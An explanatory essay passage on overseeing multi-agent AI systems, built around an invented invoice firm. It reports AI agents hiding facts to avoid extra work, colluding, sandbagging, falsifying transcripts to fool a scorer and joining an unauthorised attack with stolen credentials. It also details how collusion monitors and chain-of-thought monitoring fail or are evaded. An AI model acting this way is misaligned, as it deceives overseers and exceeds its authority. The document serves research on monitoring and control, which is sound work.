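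Liang and Xu also ran a large version of the third check by repeating the negotiations with numerical offers but no written messages. Agreements fell only from 98.9% to 96.4% of negotiations. But when GPT-5-mini played both sides, the buyer's share of the gains rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, so written messages seem to have helped the seller. Five of the nine models showed no detectable change in how they divided the gains. A developer can't assume that messages influence one model just because they influence another.

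All these tasks gave agents a reason to mislead one another. The invoice subagents work for the same firm and should have the same goal, so the rates in these experiments are a poor estimate of how often they would deceive. The experiments do show that current models can leave a fact from their private reasoning out of their messages when disclosing it would have a downside for them. For the delivery subagent, the downside was only some extra work.

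### Are short-lived subagents too limited to deceive?

Small, short-lived subagents may have too little context to mislead anyone deliberately. To do that, a subagent has to know something the recipient doesn't, have a reason to hide it, and predict what the recipient would do with it. A subagent that sees one invoice and one contract, and can answer only "match" or "mismatch", will probably lack both the reason and the ability to predict, because it doesn't know who will read its answer or what will happen next.

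The argument is therefore sound for very narrow tasks if the subagent keeps no memory, has no contact with other subagents and gains nothing by giving one answer rather than another. It is weaker for the delivery subagent, which needed to know only that four scans were faint and that reporting them would create more work. The subagent could learn both facts within a single short task.

A short-lived subagent can also have extensive context, because one prompt can supply a long history. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) adapted the game *Secret Hitler* by giving a model an invented transcript of earlier play and starting it in the sixth round. The model was secretly the leader of the fascist side, and the other players were demanding to know its allegiance. The prompt alone put the model in a situation where telling the truth would probably lose the game and lying might win it. An orchestrator can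 give a new subagent similar context by pasting a long project history into its instructions.

The trading experiment in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* gives the short-life argument mixed support. Showing agents past history increased deception and widened the gap between private and public comments by 14.8 words, so it may help to withhold history. But agents were most guarded and deceptive in the first round, when they had the least history. They became more open in the final round, when telling the truth could no longer reduce their profits. The profit at stake seems to have mattered at least as much as how long the agents had been running.

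Shared weights weaken the argument further. Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training. If training rewarded reports that orchestrators accepted without further questions, every copy might have learned to leave out doubts. A subagent with that habit wouldn't need to work out a deception during its short run, so its chain of thought might never mention one.

This also makes it less useful to compare several subagents' reports. Suppose each of three subagents has a 10% chance of hiding a certain problem. If their choices are independent, the chance that all three hide it is

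0.1³ = 0.1%.

If the three copies always make the same choice because they share a habit, the chance is 10%. Real copies would probably fall between this case and fully independent choices, since differences in their instructions and randomness in their output would sometimes lead them to act differently. Using a different model for one of the three would make independent choices more likely, though models trained on similar data and tasks may still share some habits.

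**Notes left for successors** can let a short-lived subagent draw on much longer experience. One July agent lost its recent memory when its machine was reset, then found its own messages on the board and didn't remember sending them. Some agents also seem to have backed up their notes there in case of a reset. When the board's founder handed over its work, its successor read that the founder had already inspected a piece of source code, so the successor decided not to check it again. METR quotes this as part of a friendly handover, but a false or incomplete note could have spread the same way.

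A developer who relies on subagents being short-lived should therefore treat notes as messages, even when an agent writes them only for itself. The developer could sometimes start a successor without the notes and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. If it doesn't, the notes may contain a mistake or a plan, or simply useful information the successor lacked.

A subagent with too little context to deceive may also have too little to recognize what it should report. For example, a delivery subagent that hasn't been told of the suspicion about invoice 42 has no particular reason to mention an odd date on its receipt. The developer might get fewer deliberate omissions but more innocent ones, and would need an orchestrator or a person who knows enough about the whole job to ask about what the subagents left out.

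## Testing a message monitor before relying on it

No employee has time to question every subagent, so the invoice firm would probably leave most of this checking to a message monitor. But a monitor can give sensible-sounding verdicts and still miss most of the misleading messages, so the firm has to test the monitor on cases where the answer is already known. Such tests are easy to get wrong. Some detectors have separated colluding groups of agents from honest ones almost perfectly, but a later study found that these detectors couldn't tell agents that colluded from agents that had refused to.

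### Planning the test

Suppose the firm's main worry is that two subagents might work together to get a suspicious invoice paid. It could test a monitor for this in six steps:

1. **Define the behaviour.** The firm might call it collusion when two subagents know of a reason to hold an invoice and agree to keep it from the orchestrator. It also has to decide whether an attempt counts if the orchestrator holds the invoice anyway. A strategically bland report by a single subagent needs a separate test, because a monitor may be good at catching one and bad at catching the other.
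2. **Build harmful and harmless cases.** Both should use the same kinds of invoices and instructions, so that the monitor can't separate them by subject. Half the messages can be harmful, as in the Sentinel Agents test, but the firm then has to recalculate precision for real traffic, where harm is much rarer.
3. **Keep some settings unseen.** If the developers adjust the monitor on cases about changed bank accounts, the final test should include other schemes, such as duplicate invoices, and instructions in new wordings.
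4. **Fix the alarm threshold.** The firm can do this with harmless cases alone. If it accepts false alarms in 1% of harmless runs, it can score 199 of them and set the threshold at the second-highest score. A new harmless run of the same kind then has about a 2 in 200 chance of scoring higher.
5. **Measure recall and false alarms on the unseen cases.** This takes many harmless runs. With only 80, a single false alarm already puts the rate above 1%.
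6. **Measure the delay.** The clock should start at the first harmful message, and the firm should count alarms that arrive after the payment separately.

If the firm chooses the threshold after seeing the final results, it will tend to pick one that suits those particular cases, and the monitor will do worse on the next batch.

### Honest agents that look guilty

The harmless cases are the hardest part to get right. In the invoice system, the payment and price subagents uncovered the problem by exchanging messages about invoice 42 without involving the orchestrator. If the honest agents in a test never talk privately, a monitor can get a perfect score by flagging every private conversation. Once in use, it would flag the kind of exchange that the firm most wants its subagents to have.

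An honest agent may also argue openly for one outcome. A subagent might urge the firm to pay an invoice because the supplier is about to stop deliveries. If only the colluders in a test argue for payment, the monitor may learn to treat arguing for payment as evidence of collusion.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, built a test with several groups of this kind. Committees of three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and a "target" option. In 1,000 runs, some agents had a secret instruction to steer the vote towards the target without anyone noticing. If there were at least two of them, they also had a private channel. Another 1,900 runs were harmless:

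| Harmless group | Runs | Mistake that it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary committees | 700 | Flagging normal discussion |
| Agents that coordinate privately for an honest reason | 600 | Treating private messages as guilt |
| Agents that receive the secret instruction and refuse it | 300 | Treating the instruction as guilt |
| Agents that openly prefer the target | 150 | Treating a preference as guilt |
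| Committees under open pressure to choose the target because of cost | 150 | Treating support for the target as guilt |

The two researchers added most of these groups after their first version turned out to be too easy. In that version, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers inside the model while it writes), had an AUROC of 1.00. But it gave failed attempts the same high scores as successful ones, and it always flagged a "colluder" that had no partners.

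A very crude monitor can show whether a test has this problem. Mohsin and Rahman tried a classifier given only the number and length of an agent's messages, its place in the speaking order and the size of the committee. It separated colluders from agents in ordinary committees with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC was only 0.54, little better than chance, when the comparison was with agents that had received the instruction and refused it.

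### Comparing what agents say with what they do

A monitor that reads messages can detect only talk, and agents that discuss a scheme may never carry it out. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures talk and action separately. It measures action by regret, the gap between the result the agents got and the best result they could have got.

To see how it works, suppose the firm adds a tax subagent and lets all four subagents choose from six batches of invoices. The batches are worth 10, 9, 8, 7, 4 and 3 points, and a second subagent that picks the same batch gains nothing. The best joint plan is to do the top four, for 34 points. The price and payment subagents secretly agree to take the best two and tell the others that the next two are already taken:

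| Subagent | Points from its batch | Best it could have got, if the others' choices stayed the same | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Payment | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Tax | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The group earns 26 points, so its overall regret is 34 − 26 = 8. A second measure shows who gained from the arrangement:

coalition advantage = average regret of the others − average regret of the coalition = 4.5 − 0 = 4.5

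If the price and payment subagents had taken the same two batches without lying, the others would have taken the batches worth 8 and 7. No agent could have done better by switching, and the advantage would be zero. So agents don't get a positive score just for getting the best work. But the advantage would also be 4.5 if the delivery and tax subagents had misread the list, so the measure can't be used to show that anyone meant to collude. The tester also has to know in advance which agents to treat as the coalition.

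Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models on cooperative tasks. In one condition, they gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and no reason to misuse it. In another, they also told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward. They compared both conditions with runs in which all the agents shared one public channel. GPT-5.4 rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

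| Change from the public-channel runs | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

A rise in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence that the channel had an effect. If it had none and each model was equally likely to go up or down, at least 11 would rise about a third of the time. With the private channel alone, the collusion rating rose by an average of 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, with an interval of −0.52 to 1.19, which is compatible with no change. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini many more times, they did find a gain in advantage, but they had picked that model because its first result was high.

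Across models, there was also no detectable link between how much more suspicious the conversations became and how much the coalitions gained. In some runs, agents planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions, which the paper calls "collusion on paper".

I would be cautious even about the rise in suspicious talk.

In the paper's example of a message from the condition without an instruction, an agent claims one task and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work. That is ordinary cooperation, and a judge that gives it even a slightly raised score would find more "collusion" whenever agents get another place to talk. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the extra channel. They also had three people rate 36 of the transcripts. On the simplest rating question, the judge agreed with the people about as well as they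 agreed with one another, but it agreed with them less on a question about tampering with other agents' decisions.

The experiments also show why a test should vary which agents collude. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments, which had fewer ways to affect the outcome. The invoice firm should therefore test cases in which the orchestrator colludes.

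### Detectors in unfamiliar settings

A developer who can access the models' activations can test a probe alongside a monitor that reads transcripts. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called NARCBench. The paper's probes score each agent by how much its activations resemble those of known colluders, and the detector then combines the scores. With four agents, for example, it can subtract the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2 would give 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5.

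The benchmark has three parts:

| Part | Task | Runs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Four-agent committees vote on 50 scenarios in 17 fields, such as medicine and finance | 100 | Training and testing |
| Transfer | Six other kinds of scheme, including code sabotage, share-price manipulation and slanted news | 72 | Testing only |
| Stego | Two blackjack players signal the card count through innocent table talk | 40 | Testing only |

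Half the runs in each part are honest. Colluders plan in a private channel that the monitor can't see. For the Core results, the researchers trained the probes on 16 fields and tested them on the remaining one. The AUROC was 1.00 for all four models they studied. They then applied probes trained on Core to the other two parts without retraining.

On the blackjack task, the best detector for each model had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Monitors that read the transcripts couldn't separate honest games from dishonest ones unless they first saw examples of collusive signals. Even with examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

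The Transfer tasks were much harder. On Llama-3.1-70B, the best detector caught only 38% of colluding runs at an allowed false-positive rate of 1%. The false-positive rate is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs. A single false alarm would put it at 2.8%, so the threshold had to allow none. Even a detector with no false alarms in 36 runs could plausibly have an actual false-positive rate of up to 8%.

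Alarm thresholds can also fail in a new setting even when the detector still ranks cases well. Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on their committee task and applied it to a code-review task. The probe had an AUROC of 0.994 there, but the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate gave 2.5%. When they trained on code review and applied the probe to the committee task, the rate was 4%. The invoice firm should therefore reset the threshold on its own harmless traffic before switching a monitor on, which it can do without any examples of collusion.

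The agents in NARCBench collude because their instructions tell them to. Rose and colleagues also tried their probes on a task in which nobody had told the agents to collude. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough text for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion. The best of five detectors had an AUROC of 0.73, and three were no better than chance.

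A transcript monitor might not have done better, because the agents stated collusive reasoning in only 2 of the 229 rounds. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or had just shown poor judgement, because the test's definition of the behaviour doesn't separate the two. If many of the agents were careless, a detector of deliberate collusion was right not to flag them.

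### Three pitfalls

Mohsin and Rahman attribute much of the apparent success of collusion detectors to three pitfalls in the tests. They call these outcome leakage, instruction presence and the public-record ceiling.

**Outcome leakage** happens when the monitor's input includes the result of the collusion it is supposed to detect. In the committee task, collusion succeeds when every colluder votes for the target, so successful runs always contain such votes and honest runs rarely do. A rule that only checks for a vote for the target had an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote but caught nothing before it. Two language models acting as judges scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. The equivalent for the invoice firm would be a monitor that detects fraud only after the money has gone.

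A test can also flatter a monitor by counting only successful collusion. The colluders succeeded in 412 of their 1,000 attempts. In 81% of the successes, at least one of them had argued for the target in public before the vote, but this was true of only 43% of all attempts. Imagine a monitor that catches exactly the attempts with a public argument:

| What the test counts | Cases | Cases caught | Recall |
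|---|---|---|---|
| Only successful collusion | 412 | About 334 | 81% |
| Every attempt | 1,000 | About 430 | 43% |

The monitor is the same in both rows, but its recall nearly halves when failed attempts are included, because they leave less evidence. The firm should normally count every attempt, since subagents that fail with one invoice may succeed with the next. The figure for successes is still useful for estimating how much money the monitor might save.

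**Instruction presence** is more serious. In earlier tests, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a detector could score perfectly by recognising the instruction. Testing on the agents that refused the instruction shows whether a detector does this. The NARCBench method couldn't tell these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A reconstruction of AcMAS, another published detector, flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the agents that refused.

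Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with the refusers among its harmless examples. It caught 86% of attempts before the vote at a false-positive rate of 1%. But when they removed the secret instruction and the private messages from the text that the models processed, the probe's AUROC for colluders against refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It also flagged 59% of the runs in which agents had the instruction but neither privately agreed to collude nor voted for the target. The probe's speed was also misleading, because a live version usually raised the alarm in the round when the instruction arrived, possibly before the agents had decided anything.

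To look for the decision itself, the researchers gave agents the same instruction, told them the choice was theirs, and trained a probe to separate those that colluded from those that refused. The probe still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73 when the instruction was removed. Its best version caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, and training it on more examples didn't help.

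A detector that responds mainly to instructions could still be useful if someone has hidden an instruction in a subagent's input. Probes also detected agents whose collusive goal came from training rather than an instruction, with an AUROC of up to 0.995, although the usual threshold no longer worked. But none of this is good evidence that probes would catch subagents that begin to collude on their own.

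The **public-record ceiling**, the limit on what a monitor can detect from public messages alone, affects comparisons between probes and monitors that read text. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so the public discussion contained very little evidence. To estimate this limit, the researchers had a model label the option that each message supported, then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier caught 5% of attempts, compared with the probe's 86%. Most of that gap therefore comes from evidence missing from the public discussion rather than from how carefully a monitor reads it.

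The ceiling applies only to the public discussion, however, and the colluders made their arrangements in a private channel that the text monitors weren't allowed to read. A developer who logs every channel would have those messages too. On another team's recordings, in which agents colluded openly in the channel, the researchers' probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.89. The invoice firm should therefore check whether its existing monitor receives all the messages before buying a more sophisticated detector.

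These results come from fairly small open models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and one person wrote all the scenarios. The researchers didn't test the largest commercial models as judges, and those might read the public record better. The checks are useful whatever the exact numbers turn out to be, because they show what a monitor responds to.

### From an alarm to a decision

A review system can be weak even if its monitor is good. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, looks at how AI companies review their own agents' work afterwards. A monitor flags suspicious transcripts, further filters may discard some of them, and people judge the rest. Companies test this process with synthetic attacks, transcripts they construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do.

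GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

- the share of model output that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attack transcripts that the system sends to a person
- the share of those transcripts that the person escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection

An invented example shows why the monitor's recall can't replace these figures. Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 harmful transcripts, and each percentage below applies to the transcripts left after the stage before it:

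| Stage | Share that passes | Transcripts left |
|---|---|---|
| The company monitors the transcript | 80% | 800 |
| The monitor flags it | 95% | 760 |
| Later filters send it to a person | 40% | 304 |
| The person escalates it | 75% | 228 |
| The escalation comes in time to prevent harm | 50% | 114 |

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 11.4%

The company could truthfully advertise a monitor with 95% recall, although its system prevents harm in only about one case in nine. A perfect monitor would raise the number of cases in which the system prevents harm from 114 to 120. If the filters passed on 80% of flagged attacks instead of 40%, that number would double to 228. But the change might also send people many more false alarms, and tired reviewers might then escalate a smaller share, so the company would have to measure the later stages again.

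With GovAI's disclosures, an outsider would see that the company monitors 80% of its output, 38% of the synthetic attacks reach a person (304 of 800), and people escalate 75% of those. Multiplying these figures gives 22.8%, the share of attacks that somebody escalates. This assumes that attacks are as common in monitored work as in unmonitored work. If most of them happen in the unmonitored 20%, the true share is much lower, which is a good reason to publish coverage separately for each type of deployment.

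At the time of its review, GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about this kind of monitoring. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks passed the later filters and reached a person. OpenAI had published the comparison with employees' own reports, but those reports may cover only the obvious cases. GovAI concluded that outsiders couldn't assess either system as a whole.

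The filters may matter a great deal at Anthropic, where a person sees only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts flagged after the event. Measuring the share of synthetic attacks that remain after filtering would show whether the filters discard mostly false alarms.

The shares are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, and GovAI's fifth recommendation is that they should. Instruction presence could be a problem here too. If a company creates its attacks by telling a model to misbehave, the transcripts may contain traces of that instruction that a real attack wouldn't have. To check, the company could give agents the same instruction, collect harmless transcripts from those that refuse it, and see whether the monitor flags them.

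The invoice firm could test its system by planting synthetic attacks among its ordinary messages without telling reviewers which ones they are. It would disconnect the payment system for those cases. If it planted 100 attacks and 38 reached a person, the true share that reach a person would probably be between 29% and 48%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to show that most of the attacks were not reaching anyone.

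## Reading messages compared with reading chains of thought

Even a well-tested message monitor will miss a plan that a subagent never puts into a message. For example, the delivery subagent's decision to keep quiet about the faint scans appeared only in its chain of thought. The invoice firm might therefore prefer to read chains of thought, but it may not be able to get them. Chains of thought also have gaps, some of which messages can fill.

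| | Messages | Chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| What the text must contain for the task to succeed | Facts, instructions and results that the recipient needs and can't get elsewhere | Working that is too long for the model to do without writing it down |
| What it can omit | The sender's reasons and doubts, and anything the recipient can do without | Quick judgements, habits from training, and anything else that needs no written steps |
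| Who can obtain it | Whoever runs the channel, unless the messages are encrypted | Usually only the company that runs the model |
| Volume | Small | Far larger |
| How training may distort it | Training directly rewards messages that get the desired response from the recipient | Training can change the reasoning even if the developer never grades it |

Outsiders usually see much less of the reasoning than of the messages. The researchers who studied the agents' posts on the German wiki had no chains of thought. METR had them, but OpenAI let it quote only thirty snippets, to protect intellectual property, so METR's public report paraphrases others. A firm that rents a model may get only a summary of the reasoning, or nothing, but it can read the messages if its own software carries them.

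A developer can decide not to grade chains of thought during training, but can't keep training from shaping messages, because a message affects what the recipient does and therefore whether the team succeeds.

Leaving chains of thought ungraded protects them only partly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways reasoning might become harder to monitor. A developer might train against a monitor, accidentally let chains of thought leak into the grading, or build models that reason without words. The same model also writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so habits that training encourages in the answer can spread to the reasoning. The paper studies a further cause, a reward that doesn't measure what the developer wanted.

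### What a task forces agents to write down

The best reason to trust a message or a chain of thought is that the agents can't do the job without it. For chains of thought, Roger argues that a model has to write down any working that is too long for one forward pass. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) says that Emmons and colleagues used this argument in 2025 to explain why chain-of-thought monitoring had failed in earlier experiments. The models in those experiments could have answered without writing anything, so their reasoning may have been a justification for an answer they had already reached. Emmons and colleagues argued that reasoning becomes monitorable when the model needs it.

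Dividing a task has a similar effect on messages. If only the payment subagent knows which bank accounts look wrong, the orchestrator can't hold the right invoices until the subagent tells it. But the necessary message can be very short. Suppose the orchestrator knows that it must hold exactly two of the 60 invoices and needs to find out which. There are 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 possible pairs, so the message has to carry

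log₂ 1,770 ≈ 10.8 bits,

or about as much as eleven answers to yes-or-no questions. "Hold 17 and 42" is enough. The subagent may add its reasons, but the task doesn't force it to.

A chain of thought usually has to contain more than that, because the working is longer than the result, but it may not have to contain the motive. "Mentioning the scans means more work" is a simple thought that could influence a decision in a single forward pass, while the model writes about something else. The orchestrator can also pay the invoices without being told the motive. The delivery subagent wrote its motive down, although neither the difficulty of its task nor the division of labour required it to.

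Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of necessity, which make it easier to see where the argument stops working. The invoice examples here are invented:

| Level | What the model needs the chain of thought for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The price subagent can see at once that a price matches the contract. |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | It has to convert a currency and apply a discount, but a wish to avoid extra work can still affect its report in one pass. |
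| 2 | Processing the factor that the monitor is looking for | The wish to avoid extra work biases the calculation itself, so the model can't process it separately. |
| 3 | A sustained series of steps mainly about that factor | It works out how to keep the orchestrator from asking questions. |

They tested the first three levels by changing one detail in a prompt and measuring how the answers changed. In a medical task, a model had to choose a diagnosis from a patient's record. Suppose it is right in 50% of runs when the record gives the patient's sex, and in 40% when it doesn't. Then sex influenced at least

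(50 − 40) / 50 = 20%

of the correct answers. If only 1% of the chains of thought behind those answers mention this influence, the monitorability score is 1 / 20 = 0.05, where 1 would mean that the reasoning mentions the influence at least as often as the experiment can prove it occurred. To make sure that the model needed its chain of thought, the researchers counted only answers that it would give less than 1% of the time without one.

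In the real results, sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the models almost never mentioned either. The four models came from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and had no incentive to hide anything. The method also assumes that an influence of this size should appear in the reasoning. But the experiment shows that a chain of thought can be necessary for an answer and still omit part of what produced that answer.

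The researchers expect monitoring to work at level 3 if the model has to spend enough consecutive steps on the factor in question, but they didn't test this. If they are right, chains of thought should be good evidence of long, difficult plans and poor evidence of simple motives. They note that even at level 3, a model might write unrelated words during those steps.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses the quantity I(Z; O | X) to study monitorability. It measures how much the chain of thought Z reveals about the output O to someone who already knows the prompt X. If it is zero, reading the chain of thought can't help predict the output. A positive value doesn't guarantee that reading it will help, because a real monitor may fail to use information that an ideal one would. In the paper's model, the property the monitor looks for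 depends only on the prompt and the output. The model therefore suits questions such as whether a program cheats on its tests, but not questions about why the agent wrote it.

### From encouraging results to lower monitorability

According to Bürger and colleagues, Baker and colleagues reported in March 2025 that a monitor reading frontier models' chains of thought was highly reliable at catching the models cheating on coding tasks. Later studies of monitoring for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, had mixed results.

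In a July 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues argued that monitorable reasoning is an excellent tool that developers are lucky to have and could lose, according to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* describes what seems to be the same paper, which called the tool valuable but "fragile". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author.

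OpenAI published a set of monitorability evaluations in December 2025. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) later ran six of them on 12 models. A monitor reads a model's chain of thought and some information about the task, but not the final answer, and has to predict something about the model's behaviour. The evaluations are of three types:

- **Intervention evaluations** add something to the prompt, such as a hint, an incentive to answer wrongly or a remembered fact about the user. The monitor has to tell whether it influenced the response. The questions also run without the addition, which shows whether it had any effect.
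- **Process evaluations** ask how the model reached its answer, for example whether it used a particular theorem.
- **Outcome-property evaluations** ask about the output, for example whether the model's code cheats.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* also measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what to write in its chain of thought. A more controllable model could in principle leave out whatever a monitor looks for. But the relationship between controllability and monitorability varied with the kind of control and the evaluation, so higher controllability doesn't reliably predict lower monitorability.

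OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Forkast reports that controllability rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, but the overview gives no figures. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a passage of the system card that reports significantly lower monitorability than Sol's at most output lengths. The drop in monitorability therefore probably isn't just because Astra writes less.

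When told to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the necessity argument, but tasks that need little reasoning, such as deleting a file, can still do a lot of damage.

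OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. But monitorability also fell without such instructions. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the system card as saying that the standard evaluations showed a decrease too, and these include conditions where OpenAI did nothing to change what the model revealed.

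Lower monitorability also makes a low number of flags harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. For example, if each model misbehaved in 1% of tasks, and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's cases and 40% of Astra's, Sol would get 432 flags and Astra 216. These rates are invented, and a drop that large in the monitor's recall may be unlikely, especially if the flags depended more on actions than on reasoning. In a note added on 9 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions readers to interpret the absence of observed failures alongside the limits of monitoring.

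Astra's architecture may be part of the explanation. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it as a looped transformer, a model that can pass its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Roger's estimate of the steps available to a model would then become

serial steps ≈ number of layers × number of loops × number of tokens written.

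With four loops, a model could perform the same number of steps while writing a quarter of the tokens. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning.

Looping doesn't reduce the need for messages, because separate subagents still have to send one another their findings, however much reasoning each can do without writing it out. The invoice firm controls how it divides the work and which channels it opens, but not the architecture of a model it rents. Messages are therefore a more dependable source for the firm than chains of thought, although they contain less information.

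Firms in this position would benefit from regular figures on monitorability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out a sequence of five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, and proposes that developers disclose an indicator for each. Developers could choose how to measure them. When several indicators look bad at once, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed.

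### Do agents notice that someone is reading their thoughts?

A monitor's actions can also reveal its presence. *Opening the Box Changes the Cat* (Jalilifard, Raimundo and Rocha, 2026) tested whether agents would work out that a monitor was reading their reasoning. Each agent was given an ordinary office job and an instruction to do something harmful in secret. In one simulation, the agent sorted documents and was told to give a user administrator rights. In the other, it emailed bills to clients and was told to leak confidential documents.

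Claude Opus 5.5 read the agents' reasoning and looked for harmful plans. When it intervened, the agent received one of five signals. The researchers tested each combination of five models, five signals and two jobs in 20 runs of ten episodes, or 10,000 episodes in total. Agents remembered earlier episodes in the same run. Another instance of Claude Opus 5.5 rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each agent suspected that someone was reading its thoughts. An agent counted as having noticed if it stated this as a hypothesis (level 4) or was confident of it (level 5).

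Sonnet 4.5 noticed far more often than Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3, so the table shows it separately from their average. Each figure is an average over both jobs.

| What the agent experienced | Sonnet 4.5 noticed | Other four models noticed |
|---|---|---|
| A message that it was blocked for suspicious activities | 16% | 0.9% |
| The same message after about half of its harmful attempts | 12% | 1.1% |
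| A plain timeout | 2% | 0% |
| A delay of about five minutes | 0.5% | 0% |
| The system reversed or changed its action | 14% | 0.6% |

Across all conditions, agents noticed in about 2% of episodes. The paper emphasises that even weak signals can be enough, which is true of Sonnet 4.5, but in 18 of the 20 combinations that involved a timeout or a delay, no agent reached level 4. The setup also made noticing easier than usual, because the researchers told agents that the system had no network slowdowns or other technical faults. On the other hand, the ratings cover only suspicions that agents wrote down, so they may miss some cases where an agent noticed.

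Opus 4.5 noticed less often than Sonnet 4.5 that someone was reading its thoughts, even though it is generally the more capable model, so noticing doesn't depend on ability alone. After explicit blocking messages, Opus 4.5 abandoned the secret task in about 28% of episodes, compared with about 1% for Sonnet 4.5. Blocking can therefore discourage some models even if they don't realise that someone is reading their thoughts.

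Because the researchers instructed the agents to do harm, the study can't show how often an ordinary subagent would look for a monitor. But it gives developers a reason to explain no more than necessary when they block an action. A monitor that holds messages creates similar clues, though the study didn't test one.

### The Hugging Face attack in both records

The July attack on Hugging Face is an unusually good case for comparing messages with chains of thought because METR had most of both. A reader could learn from the messages alone that agents were dividing up the work, trying to fool the scorer and sharing stolen credentials. The messages were poorer evidence of why each agent took part.

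METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives that 100 agents expressed in their transcripts when they joined the attack during its busiest hour for newcomers. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
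| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Get the target program reset | 25 |
| Help peers or the group | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, someone who read only the assignments on the board would have overestimated how many agents joined because another agent told them to.

The reasoning also showed that agents knew they were doing something they shouldn't. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but carried on because its task was impossible and, in its words, "peers doing it". METR looked for this awareness in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found strong evidence that it was common. It found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. At least one agent privately judged the activity malicious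 and decided to stay out of it, which is the kind of decision that might never produce a message.

Agents were just as open in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer. They worked hard to falsify the actions in their transcripts but seemed uninterested in disguising their thoughts, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged? Yes transcript." METR isn't sure why they didn't seem to care. OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned that scorers don't look there. In that case, agents could become less open if they came to believe that scorers read their reasoning.

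Chains of thought can also be mistaken, and in those cases the messages may be the better guide. After the founder of the main board posted its request for ideas, it saw other agents posting and concluded that they had all discovered messaging at the same time. The order of the messages shows that it had started the board and the others had followed.

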